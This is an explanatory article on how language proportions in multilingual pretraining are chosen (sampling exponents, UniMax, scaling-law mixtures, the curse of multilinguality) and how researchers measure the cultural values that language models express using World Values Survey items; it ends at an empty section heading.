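# Language Proportions in Multilingual Pretraining and the Cultural Values of Language Models

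## What are language proportions, and what does it mean for a model to have a culture's values?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from an enormous collection of writing, mostly from the web, that usually includes many languages in very unequal amounts. A model's language proportions are the shares of that text in English, Chinese, Spanish, Swahili and so on. These shares depend partly on what is on the web and partly on what developers choose. They affect how well the model works in each language, and some researchers think they also affect which society's moral, religious and political attitudes its answers resemble. The effect on attitudes is harder to establish, partly because "having a culture's values" can mean several different things.

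### Pretraining and the mixture

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. A program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed list. The model then receives a stretch of text with a token missing and gives a probability to every token that could fill the gap. The training procedure compares those probabilities with what the author wrote and adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability. It repeats this with new stretches of text for a very long time.

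The exercise comes in two common versions. In next-token prediction, the gap is always at the end. After "The capital of Kenya is", a good model puts most of its probability on "Nairobi". The models behind today's chatbots learn this way. In masked prediction, the gap can fall anywhere. *mT5* (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020) used this version to train a multilingual Google model with a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens. The researchers hid 15% of the tokens, in runs of three on average, and trained the model to restore them, using roughly a trillion tokens of text.

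The two versions have much the same consequence for values. At this stage, the model learns whatever patterns help it predict the text, including patterns in people's opinions, and nobody tells it what is true or good. If most sentences in the collection that begin "Abortion is" continue in a particular way, a model that predicts well will tend to continue them that way too.

The pretraining mixture is the set of proportions in which text from different languages or sources goes into pretraining, and the web is a lopsided starting point. In August 2026, English was the language of 49.5% of websites, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Yet Xue and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly 80% of the world's people do not speak English. How much people write online depends on their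 internet access and their reasons to publish, so a language's share of online text can differ greatly from its share of speakers. Many people also publish in a second language to reach more readers. Common Crawl, the organisation whose free copies of the web are used in many training collections, describes English as overrepresented there, and in December 2024 it launched a project to include more text in other languages.

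The gap is easiest to see in what it took to build mT5's training text. For an earlier English-only collection, a single month's copy of the web (April 2019) had been plenty. To cover 101 languages, Xue and colleagues used all 71 monthly copies then in existence, because some of the languages were so scarce. They also had to drop a cleaning rule that kept only lines ending in English punctuation, since many languages end their sentences with other marks. (Left in place, the rule would have thrown out good text in those languages for no reason except that it wasn't English.)

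Developers can choose how much of each language to train a model on, rather than keeping the proportions found on the web. But a larger share for one language means a smaller share for the others, which is why Xue and colleagues call the choice a zero-sum game. A model trained too many times on the little text available in a low-resource language will start to memorise it, while a model trained too little on a high-resource language, one with abundant text, will learn that language less well than it could. Developers usually set the proportions with a formula that raises low-resource languages somewhat above their natural share.

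Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it further on example answers, then have people or other models rate competing answers, and adjust it toward the ones rated highly. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, describe pretraining as giving a model a starting distribution of human opinions, which post-training then shifts toward the opinions in the rating data. A chatbot's answer about abortion therefore has at least two sources, pretraining and post-training, and the pretraining mixture affects only the first.

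### Values surveys and the cultural map

To say that a model's answers resemble those of one society, researchers need a record of how societies answer. They mostly use the World Values Survey (WVS), a questionnaire on moral, religious, political and social attitudes. Since 1981 it has collected the views of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries, according to *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's. Most model studies use the survey's seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, often pooled with its sister survey, the European Values Study. The combined data include over 156,000 respondents in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave of the WVS began in January 2024.

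According to the International Household Survey Network, which catalogues the data, the organisers write a master questionnaire in English and have it translated, in many cases with an independent translation back into English as a check. A country's questionnaire should exist in every language that at least 15% of its people speak as a first language. That rule has produced more than 50 translations, which helps research on models because the same questions are available, professionally translated, in dozens of languages.

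Three of the items give the flavour:

- How justifiable is abortion, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always)?
- How important is God in your life, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very)?
- Can most people be trusted, or do you need to be very careful in dealing with them?

People in different countries give very different answers to questions about trust and abortion. Over 60% of respondents in the Nordic countries say most people can be trusted, compared with about 26% in France and Italy and as few as 5% in Colombia and Peru, according to Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly*. When asked about abortion, 87% of the Ethiopian sample chose 1, "never justifiable", according to the raw counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023). IHSN's Chilean file shows that 34% of respondents in Chile chose 1, while the rest were spread across all the other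 numbers on the scale.

The usual summary of these hundreds of items is the cultural map of the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. It has two axes, each based on five items, which are listed in *Inglehart’s values*. The vertical axis runs from "traditional" to "secular-rational". A person at the traditional end rates God 10 and abortion 1, is very proud of their nationality, would welcome more respect for authority, and thinks children should above all learn obedience and religious faith. A person at the secular-rational end gives the opposite answers. The horizontal axis runs from "survival" to "self-expression". A person at the self-expression end is happy, trusts other people, has signed a petition, finds homosexuality justifiable, and ranks free speech and a say in government above order and stable prices.

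The positions come out of a calculation, which Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, reproduced on 393,536 individual responses. They first restated each answer as its distance from the average answer, in standard deviations, so that a 1-to-10 item and a 1-to-4 item count on the same footing. Next came principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sums of the ten answers that capture as much as possible of the difference between respondents. They kept the two best sums and rotated them so that each item weighs heavily on one and lightly on the other. Every respondent then has two scores, PC1 and PC2, which a fixed rule stretches and shifts into map coordinates:

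horizontal = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

vertical = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A country's position on the map is the average of its respondents' positions. Researchers can use the same calculation to place a model on the map from its ten answers, then measure its distance from each country. However, scoring a model's answers and deciding how much to trust them present additional problems.

The map's two axes account for only 39% of the variation in answers to these ten items, so two countries, or a country and a model, can be close together on the map even though their answers differ considerably. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) also offers a theory of history, describing the drift of richer and better-educated populations toward the secular, self-expressive upper right corner as an "emancipatory moral progression". One can use the coordinates without accepting that every society ought to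 move toward that corner.

### Four meanings of "having a culture's values"

In Ethiopia, for example, nearly nine in ten people interviewed chose 1 on the abortion item. A researcher can do four quite different things with a model in this case.

1. Ask it what share of Ethiopians told the survey that abortion is never justifiable. This tests knowledge of a culture. The question has a correct answer, and a model that replies "a large majority" has more or less got it.
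2. Put the item to it with no country named. Tao and colleagues did this by telling the model to respond as "an average human being". Suppose it replies 7. No reply is correct here; the 7 is simply the value the model expresses by default, and researchers can ask which population it sits closest to.
3. Tell it to answer as an average person born and living in Ethiopia. This is cultural prompting, and it tests imitation. A 7 would now be a poor answer and a 1 a good one.
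4. Put the item to it in Amharic, one of Ethiopia's main languages, again with no country named. If the 7 becomes a 3, the answer depends on the query language.

A model needs some knowledge of a culture to imitate it, but neither that knowledge nor the ability to imitate determines which values the model expresses by default. Tao and colleagues' results for OpenAI's GPT-4o illustrate this. When the prompt named no country, the model's answers placed it 4.10 units from Jordan on the cultural map. When told to answer as a Jordanian, it came within 0.36, so it could give something close to Jordanian answers but didn't do so unprompted. Its default answers were only 0.20 units from Finland's, but the distance grew to 2.43 when the prompt asked it to answer as a Finn, which shows that a model can match a country's values rather well by default and still imitate its people poorly.

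The query language differs from the other three because the user has not asked for anything cultural. A person who writes in Amharic may be Ethiopian and want an answer that fits Ethiopian life, or may just be more comfortable in Amharic. If the answer changes with the language, the language might serve as a hint about who is asking, or the model might be drawing on what Amharic text contains. To separate the effect of language from that of naming a country, Liu and colleagues asked in English with and without an instruction to answer as a member of the target country, then repeated both versions in the local language.

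Talk of a model "expressing" values implies nothing about whether it holds any. The word covers only the answers that come out.

### Language, country and culture

Surveys from Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, indicate that a language does not come with one set of values. Much of the writing on this subject nevertheless treats "English" as if it meant "American", or "Spanish" as if it meant "Hispanic culture". The table combines findings on abortion from *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026) with figures on religion from Pew's *Topline Questionnaire* (2024).

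| Shared language | Country | Abortion is morally unacceptable (2025) | Religion is very important in my life (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Mexico | 60% | 47% |
| Spanish | Spain | 27% | 22% |
| English | Kenya | 81% | 90% |
| English | United States | 47% | 38% |

(The American version of the abortion question had "morally wrong" in place of "morally unacceptable". English is an official language in Kenya, alongside Swahili, and many Kenyans speak other languages at home.)

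On both questions, Mexico is closer to the United States than to Spain. If a model gives more conservative answers in Spanish than in English, it may have moved toward Mexico's values and away from Spain's, so the shift can't simply be described as a move toward the values of Spanish speakers. Tao and colleagues point out the same difficulty for Arabic, Chinese, English and Portuguese, each of which is spoken in countries with different values. A single population can also use several languages. Singapore, for example, has official questionnaires in several languages, including Chinese and English.

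People within a country also disagree about values. In the United States, 94% of liberals and 30% of conservatives think abortion should be legal in all or most cases, a gap that Pew Research Center's *Support for legal abortion is widespread in many places, especially in Europe* found to be the widest of any country it could compare. When the WVS asked Americans in 2017 how important God was in their lives on a scale of 1 to 10, 39% chose 10 and 16% chose 1, according to the raw counts in IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024). The average of those answers describes few Americans, and a country's point on the cultural map is the same kind of average.

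Developers measure the proportions of a pretraining mixture by language, which leaves out who wrote the text and where. An editorial against abortion from a Nairobi newspaper and an editorial in favour of it from New York both count as English. Raising the Spanish share could mean adding more text from Madrid or more from Guadalajara, and these could affect the model's answers differently, if they affect them at all.

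### Three claims

People who write about culture and language models make three claims, often in one breath:

- Models lean Western. Their answers to survey items lie closer to those of English-speaking and Western European populations than to anyone else's. ("English-speaking" here means countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia. Kenya does not count, although plenty of Kenyans speak English.)
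- Their answers vary with the query language.
- The language mixture is the cause.

Each of these could be true without the others. A model might give the same Western-leaning answers in forty languages. Or its answers might differ from one language to the next without getting any closer to what the speakers of those languages think, or reflecting any particular culture.

The causal claim is the one people most often take for granted. It is plausible because English dominates the web, models learn from the web, and models sound Western, but other explanations fit the same facts. Tao and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the lean in OpenAI's models. The training collection may be skewed. The values of an American development team may have entered the models, and post-training is an obvious route. Or the lean may come from researchers asking their questions in English, in which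 case part of what looks like a fixed Western lean would be an effect of the query language. It is hard to separate these explanations by observing finished models, because companies change the text, the post-training and much else between versions, and publish little about any of it. The cleanest test would be to train two models that differ only in their language mixture and ask both the same questions, but that means paying for pretraining twice.

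## How do developers decide how often a model sees each language?

The usual formula for raising low-resource languages has one adjustable number in it. Developers count how much text they have in each language, raise each count to some power, and draw training examples from each language in proportion to the result:

p(L) ∝ |L|^α

Here |L| is the amount of text in language L, p(L) is the probability that the next training example comes from that language, and α is the sampling exponent. (The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get actual shares, divide each language's power by the sum of all the powers.)

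When the exponent α is 1, each language keeps the share it has in the collection. When α is 0, every count becomes 1, so a language with a trillion tokens gets the same share as a language with a million. Developers usually pick a value in between. If one language has k times as much text as another, the model sees it k^α times as often, so a thousandfold gap shrinks to a 126-fold gap at α = 0.7 and to about an eightfold gap at α = 0.3.

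Many papers write the exponent as 1/τ and call τ the sampling temperature. It is the same formula. An α of 0.7 is a τ of 1.43, an α of 0.3 is a τ of 3.33, and a higher temperature means flatter proportions. (Chatbots also have a "temperature" setting, which controls how random their wording is. That is a different thing.)

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has three languages, with 1,000 billion, 100 billion and 1 billion tokens of text, and has enough compute to train on 500 billion tokens. Raising each language's token count, in billions, to the power α = 0.3 gives 7.94, 3.98 and 1. These add up to 12.92, so the languages' shares are 61.5%, 30.8% and 7.7%. The smallest language's share of the 500 billion tokens is about 39 billion, but the developer has only 1 billion, so the model has to train on the same text about 39 times.

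| α | Shares (large / medium / small) | Epochs (large / medium / small) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.8% / 9.1% / 0.09% | 0.45 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 82.8% / 16.5% / 0.7% | 0.41 / 0.83 / 3.3 |
| 0.3 | 61.5% / 30.8% / 7.7% | 0.31 / 1.5 / 39 |
| 0 | 33.3% / 33.3% / 33.3% | 0.17 / 1.7 / 167 |

An epoch is one full pass over a language's text. The model sees less than half an epoch of the large language whatever the value of the exponent α, so lowering α removes text that the model would have seen once. For the small language, lowering α only adds more passes over the same billion tokens, which brings a risk of memorisation.

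### Where 0.3 came from

The earliest value Xue and colleagues list is 0.7, from multilingual BERT, a 2018 Google model trained on Wikipedia in up to 104 languages. *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining* (2019) used 0.5 when choosing text for building its model's vocabulary.

A much lower value came from machine translation. In *Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation in the Wild*, Arivazhagan, Bapna and colleagues (2019) trained a single Google system to translate between English and 102 other languages. Their data had 25 billion sentence pairs, with tens of thousands for the language with the least data and almost 2 billion for the language with the most. They compared natural proportions, nearly equal proportions and a compromise at τ = 5, which is α = 0.2. The scores below are for translation out of English and are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation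 (higher is better).

| Training | 25 largest languages | 52 in the middle | 25 smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model per language pair | 29.3 | 17.5 | 11.7 |
| One model, α = 1 | 28.6 | 15.1 | 6.2 |
| One model, α = 0.2 | 28.0 | 16.9 | 12.8 |
| One model, α = 0.01 | 27.2 | 16.8 | 12.9 |

With natural proportions, the smallest languages scored about half as high as they did with separate models. Flattening the proportions doubled their score, and α = 0.2 kept nearly all of that gain while restoring more than half of what the largest languages had lost. In translation into English, the largest languages fell further behind their separate models, scoring 33.9 at α = 0.2 compared with 37.6.

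(The paper prints the exponent as τ where it must mean 1/τ, since an exponent of 100 would hand almost everything to the largest language. *Evaluating the Cross-Lingual Effectiveness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2019), which also sets τ to 5, has it the right way up.)

The commonly used value of α, 0.3, comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), which introduced XLM-R, a Facebook model trained by masked prediction on 100 languages. To choose α, the researchers trained 100-language models on Wikipedia at several values and compared the results in two high-resource languages (English and French) and two low-resource ones (Swahili and Urdu). Higher values improved results in English and French but worsened them in Swahili and Urdu, and the researchers judged 0.3 best overall. They then used 0.3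 on a far bigger collection from Common Crawl, which had on average about a hundred times as much text for low-resource languages. The best exponent for one collection may not be the best for another where text is distributed differently across languages.

XLM-R is the best-known example of α = 0.3, but it may not have used that value. *Analyzing the Mono- and Cross-Lingual Pretraining Dynamics of Multilingual Language Models* (2022) describes a replication of XLM-R at α = 0.7 and mentions that the original model also used 0.7, although the XLM-R paper reported 0.3. If that is right, the Wikipedia comparison would still stand, but XLM-R's success would not be evidence for the lower value.

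mT5 doesn't depend on this, because Xue and colleagues ran their own comparison. They trained mT5-Large, a version with 1.2 billion parameters, at α = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and tested it on XNLI, a benchmark that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The model practised the task on English examples only, and then had to do it in 15 languages. These are its accuracies, in percent:

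| Language | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| Spanish | 83.4 | 84.2 | 85.3 |
| Russian | 81.2 | 81.5 | 82.8 |
| Swahili | 75.4 | 75.4 | 70.6 |
| Urdu | 73.9 | 73.5 | 71.7 |
| Average of all 15 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 80.7 |

The exponent hardly matters on average. It matters a good deal for Swahili and apparently not at all for English, even though raising it from 0.3 to 0.7 takes English from about 11 times as many training examples as Swahili to roughly 275 times as many.

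The trade-off between large and small languages is less clear on another benchmark, XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. Moving from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the scores for Russian (74.7 to 73.1) and Spanish (81.8 to 78.7) but raised the score for Hindi (73.4 to 74.6). So I would not rely on a difference of a point or two in a single language, though Swahili's drop of nearly five points is harder to dismiss.

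Xue and colleagues chose a setting that gave English 5.67% of mT5's training examples, Russian 3.71% and Swahili 0.50%, although English makes up about 46% of the pages in the collection. In the worked example, the same exponent left the largest language with 61.5%. English's share is much smaller here because α fixes only the ratios between languages, and mT5's training examples were divided among 107 sets of text (101 languages, six of them also in Latin letters). Training on a trillion tokens covered about 2% of the available English and went through the Swahili about five times.

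### Capping the repeats

A single exponent, α, has to set both how training is divided among languages with plenty of text and how often languages with little text are repeated. In the worked example, a developer who wants the two larger languages to be roughly equal has to push α toward 0, which repeats the smallest language's text more than a hundred times. In practice, the settings used for mT5 also repeat the scarcest languages over 100 times, according to *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023).

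Their alternative, UniMax, replaces the exponent with a limit of N epochs per language. It works through the languages from the one with the least text to the one with the most. At each language, it divides the remaining budget equally among the languages that don't yet have a share. The language gets that equal share or N epochs of its text, whichever is smaller.

Take the same three languages, with a cap of four epochs:

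1. An equal share of 500 billion tokens is 167 billion. Four epochs of the smallest language are only 4 billion, so it gets 4 billion.
2. That leaves 496 billion for two languages, or 248 billion each. For the middle language this is about two and a half epochs, which is under the cap, so it gets 248 billion.
3. The largest language gets the remaining 248 billion, a quarter of its text.

The smallest language gets 0.8% of training, close to its share at α = 0.7, while the other two get equal shares, as they would at α = 0. No single exponent produces both results.

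Chung and colleagues compared UniMax with natural proportions and with α = 0.3, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They checked for overfitting, where a model keeps improving on its training text while getting worse on text it hasn't seen, by tracking Yoruba, the language with the least data. At α = 0.3, the Large model showed no obvious overfitting, the next size up showed a little, and the 13-billion-parameter model showed a lot. With longer training, even the Large model began to overfit. The comparisons behind XLM-R and mT5 used models about the size of the Large model or smaller, so they could easily have missed the problem.

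On TyDi QA, a question-answering benchmark whose questions native speakers wrote in each language, UniMax had the best average at all three model sizes. The margin was sometimes thin. In a longer run of the Large model the scores were 83.1 for UniMax, 82.8 for α = 0.3 and 81.2 for natural proportions. The more surprising result concerns English. Natural proportions gave English 47.7% of training and UniMax gave it about 1%, yet the English score differed by only 1%. Chung and colleagues put this down to positive transfer, meaning that training on the other languages also helped with English. (All the models had further training on the benchmark's own questions, English ones included, before the test. That may have narrowed the gap.)

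A later comparison had a different result. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that covers 12 languages, with a focus on Russian. Before the main training, the team trained models on about 50 billion tokens of Wikipedia with four sampling methods and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. It depends on how a language splits into tokens, so figures can be compared along a row but not down a column.

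| Language | α = 1 | α = 0.7 | α = 0.3 | UniMax, 6 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.37 | 7.47 | 8.42 | 8.68 |
| Russian | 5.68 | 5.86 | 6.01 | 6.14 |
| French | 6.52 | 6.63 | 6.78 | 7.05 |
| German | 7.77 | 7.82 | 8.34 | 8.72 |
| Arabic | 6.17 | 6.05 | 5.88 | 6.15 |
| Bulgarian | 6.59 | 6.30 | 5.92 | 6.68 |
| "Te" (low-resource) | 3.86 | 3.55 | 3.22 | 3.87 |

("Te" is the standard code for Telugu, although Gamayun's own 12 languages include Thai and not Telugu.)

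As the formula implies, lowering α makes results worse for the four high-resource languages and better for the other three. UniMax has the worst figures for all four high-resource languages and does not improve the low-resource one. Its cap of six repeats may have been too strict for this much training, so that the low-resource language missed repeats that would still have helped. The results may also differ because the two teams measured different things. Chung and colleagues mostly report task scores after further training, and a model's English perplexity can get a fair amount worse without the model giving many more wrong answers.

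The Gamayun team prioritized high-resource languages and kept the natural proportions, but raised English from about 37% of the tokens to about 70% partway through training. A comparison model with over 70% English from the start was ahead on English benchmarks at first, but the two-stage model caught up with it and stayed ahead in the other languages. The later text was also of higher quality. The order of languages may matter as well as the totals, and a single figure for a model's English share can leave out a change like this one.

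### Choices made before the exponent applies

The formula takes |L| as given, but |L| is the outcome of earlier decisions, and some of them matter more than α does.

The simplest method is to choose how much text to collect in each language. For XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues used one Common Crawl snapshot of the web for English and twelve for every other language. This reduced the amount of English text relative to other languages by a factor of up to twelve. The sampling exponent α then dampens the effect. At α = 0.3, a twelvefold reduction in the relative amount of English text makes the model see English about half as often relative to other languages.

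Developers also measure the amount of text in each language in different units. XLM-R's sampling used sentences, mT5's used pages, UniMax uses characters and Gamayun used tokens. In mT5's collection, Turkish and Japanese have almost the same number of pages, 88 million and 87 million, so they received almost the same share of training, 1.93% and 1.92%. But the Japanese pages hold more than twice as many tokens. If Xue and colleagues had counted tokens, Japanese would have received a share nearly 30% larger than Turkish's at the same α.

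A language's real share also depends on whether its text is labelled correctly. Software guesses the language of each page and attaches a confidence to the guess. For mT5, Xue and colleagues kept pages with a confidence of at least 70%. Chung and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, which removed only 6.1% of documents overall, but 86% of the Welsh, 85% of the Sindhi and 84% of the Luxembourgish. Spot checks suggested that mislabelled documents had become much rarer. Chung and colleagues also cite an audit of mT5's collection in which only 40% of the documents filed under Marathi were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language at all. Marathi nominally made up 0.93% of mT5's training data, but its real share may have been less than half that.

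Cleaning rules can affect languages just as unevenly. The mT5 collection left out any page containing a word from a list of bad words. Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, so some entries on the list matched parts of common, harmless words. When Chung and colleagues dropped those entries, the amount of Chinese text more than doubled. Another rule kept only pages with at least three lines of 200 characters or more. Without it, mT5-Large's average on XNLI fell from 81.1 to 79.1 and its Swahili score from 75.4 to 69.4, which is a bigger loss than either change of exponent caused.

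Adding more text in a language does not help much if the text is poor. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* reports an experiment in which researchers kept the English text fixed and added increasing amounts of Russian or Chinese text from the mT5 collection. Adding Russian text steadily improved the model's Russian. Beyond a certain point, adding Chinese text barely improved its Chinese and still made its English worse. The researchers attribute this at least partly to the quality of the Chinese text.

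The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, also comes before the exponent. Developers build its fixed list of tokens from a sample of text that has its own language proportions, though Xue and colleagues used the same proportions as for training. If a language is scarce in the sample, few of its words get onto the list, and the tokenizer splits the rest into short pieces. The Gamayun team found that GPT-3's tokenizer uses an average of 6.21 tokens per Russian word and 1.08 per English word. Equal numbers of Russian and English tokens would then contain about a sixth as many Russian words as English words. For GPT-4o's tokenizer, the averages are 1.60 and 1.06. Chung and colleagues count characters instead of tokens, partly because counting tokens requires a tokenizer, and building a tokenizer already requires a decision about proportions.

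### Fitting the mixture to predicted loss

An exponent is a rule of thumb, but some recent work tries to calculate the best mixture using scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. Loss is the average penalty for poor predictions on unseen text (perplexity is the same measurement on another scale).

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, predict the loss in each language j as

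loss in j = base loss × Θ_j^(−γ)

The base loss depends on the model's size and the total amount of training text, and γ is a fitted number. Θ_j measures how useful the whole mixture is for language j. It is the sum, over all languages in the mixture, of each language's share times how much its text helps with j. Japanese text, for example, helps with Chinese much more than Spanish text does, so replacing Spanish with Japanese raises Θ for Chinese and lowers the predicted loss.

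To measure how much each language helps, Cao and colleagues use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It averages what a member adds over all the teams that member could join. Here the members are languages and the winnings are reductions in loss. Calculating it exactly for ten languages would mean training 1,023 models, one for each possible combination, so they approximate it from a single small run. They then search for the language shares with the lowest predicted total loss and train a real model on them to check the prediction.

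| Mixture | English share | Loss summed over ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| ShapleyLaw | 26.0% | 24.11 |
| Equal shares | 10.0% | 24.44 |
| α = 0.5 | 13.2% | 24.68 |
| Proportions of Common Crawl | 61.4% | 25.49 |
| Proportions of FineWeb-2, a web collection | 80.6% | 27.13 |

The calculated mixture also did better than those from two earlier scaling laws, FamilyLaw and ATLAS. However, equal shares, which require no calculation, came surprisingly close.

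The best mixture depends heavily on the goal. Cao and colleagues repeated the exercise for accuracy on HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, with English, French, Spanish, German and Croatian weighted equally. The recommended mixture was 95.7% English, 4.0% Croatian and 0.1% of each of the others. It gave an average accuracy of 35.6%, only slightly better than the 34.3% from equal shares. Still, a developer who wanted to serve all five languages equally and trusted this benchmark would train the model on almost no French, Spanish or German.

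Developers also have to decide how much each language counts, and they can't settle this by mathematics. Cao and colleagues tried weighting the ten languages equally, then adjusting for some being harder to predict. That adjustment alone cut English's share from 26.0% to 18.1%. Chung and colleagues raise the option of treating each speaker equally instead of each language.

A widely used rule of thumb says that repeating text for about four epochs is nearly as good as using fresh text, but it comes from an earlier study of models that repeated *all* their text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) ran more than 2,000 training runs at Apple in which only one part of the mixture was scarce. In the main experiments, they limited German to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed it with as much English as they needed. The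 best number of repeats rose with the amount of training and reached 15 to 20. They suggest that the constant fresh English keeps the model from settling into memorised German. Tests with French and Swahili gave consistent results.

Their formula for the value of repeated text is

effective tokens = unique tokens × (1 + r₁ × (1 − e^(−(r − 1)/r₁)))

where r is the number of epochs and r₁ is a fitted number that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. At first each pass counts almost as much as new text. Later passes add less and less, and the total levels off at (1 + r₁) times the unique tokens.

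For the billion-token language in the worked example, this suggests that 39 epochs are probably too many and that a cap of four is lower than necessary. With a cap of 20, UniMax would give it 20 billion tokens, or 4% of training, and the other two languages 240 billion each. However, 20 epochs is the best number for the scarce language alone, and it comes from models with at most 805 million parameters. Larger models overfit sooner. In the median case, following the formula also wasted 26% of the training tokens compared with the best mixture found by experiment.

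Developers use all of these methods to choose proportions that lower loss or raise task scores. None of the methods measures the values a model expresses, so any effect on those values is a by-product. mT5-Large scored 89.4 in English at both α = 0.3 and α = 0.7, but a developer could not tell from those scores whether the two models would finish a sentence about abortion the same way.

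## Does adding languages make a model worse at each of them?

The sampling exponent divides training among the languages a developer has chosen, but the developer also has to decide how many to include. In the paper that introduced XLM-R, Conneau and colleagues reported that a model of fixed size gets worse at each of its languages once it has to learn too many, and they named this the curse of multilinguality. If the effect is strong, developers have a good reason to leave out smaller languages, and the model then sees nothing written in them. Later experiments have found anything from a severe loss to none. The differences seem to come mostly from model size and the share of training the added languages took up.

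### What the languages share

Adding a language can improve a model's performance in the others, which is called positive transfer. A model that has learned from Spanish text that Nairobi is in Kenya, or how a news report is usually laid out, needs less Portuguese text to learn the same things in Portuguese. Positive transfer matters most for low-resource languages, which have the least training text.

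Other knowledge, such as the endings of Finnish nouns, is useful in only one language, but the model still has to store it. *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) attributes the curse to a model's limited number of parameters. Languages share many of these, but each also needs some of its own, so adding enough languages uses them up. When training on one language makes a model worse at another, researchers call it interference.

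Adding languages also leaves less room for each one in the tokenizer's fixed vocabulary. The models in Conneau and colleagues' experiments had a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. Divided evenly, that is about 21,000 tokens for each of 7 languages but only 1,500 for each of 100, so with 100 languages the tokenizer has to split many more words into pieces.

*Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) raises the further possibility that multilingual models have too few attention heads. These are the parts of a model that use one word to interpret another, as when "dog" shows that "bark" means a noise and not the outside of a tree. It seems unlikely that one head could do this in very different languages, or that a model could develop special heads for every language.

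### The first measurements

To see how transfer and competition balance out, Conneau and colleagues trained models on Wikipedia in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested them on XNLI, the benchmark that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, results got worse in every language. Overall accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

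Conneau and colleagues then tried wider models, which represent each token with more numbers and so have more parameters. They used 768 numbers per token for the 7-language model, 960 for a 30-language model and 1,152 for a 100-language model. The wider 30-language model caught up with the 7-language model, but the 100-language model still lagged behind. The researchers attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, the set of tokens a model can use, which had stayed at 150,000 throughout. In a separate test that supports this explanation, they enlarged a 100-language model's vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, even though they had to shrink the rest of the model to keep the total number of parameters the same.

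A shortage of vocabulary tokens can't be the whole explanation, though. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) describes models that read pictures of text and so have no token list. They got worse at their original four languages when the researchers added more languages, even with the same amount of training in each. A larger version recovered the losses.

In the 2019 experiment, every model trained for the same number of steps, so a model with more languages saw less text in each and might have done worse for that reason alone. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers*. They trained models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages, first for 125,000 steps each. They then trained for as many as 269,000 steps, so that the original 13 languages got the same number of examples in every model.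 Performance still fell as they added languages, which showed that the languages interfered with each other at this model size (about 270 million parameters).

### Who gains and who loses in small models

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 small models to measure the effect of adding languages in 252 languages. For each language, they first trained models on that language alone, with 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens where that much text existed. Then they trained new models on the same text plus up to a billion tokens from ten other languages. The target language's text and token list stayed the same, so any change had to come from adding the other languages.

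They expressed each result as an amount of text. For example, if a model trained on 1 million tokens of a language, plus text in other languages, did as well in that language as a single-language model would have done with 1.2 million tokens, the added languages were worth 20% more text.

| Target language | Smallest models | Largest models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens, best case | like 12% more text | like 33% more text |
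| 1 billion tokens, with a billion from other languages | like 88% less text | like 63% less text |

The 33% gain came from adding 100 million tokens in similar languages, which helped only as much as adding about 330,000 tokens in the target language, or a few novels' worth of text. Dissimilar languages gave a 22% gain. Adding a billion tokens did no better than adding 100 million. Chang and colleagues point out that finding more text in the target language may often be more practical.

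Adding text in other languages made models worse at high-resource languages in nearly every case, and similar languages did slightly more damage than dissimilar ones. This is odd, because similar languages helped more than dissimilar ones when the target was a low-resource language.

The largest of these models was very small, with about 46 million parameters. Both rows of the table improve with model size, as would be expected if limited capacity is the problem. Chang and colleagues still expected that a model large enough to handle tens of high-resource languages without loss would be impractical. Experiments with larger models suggest that this was too pessimistic.

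### What happens as models grow

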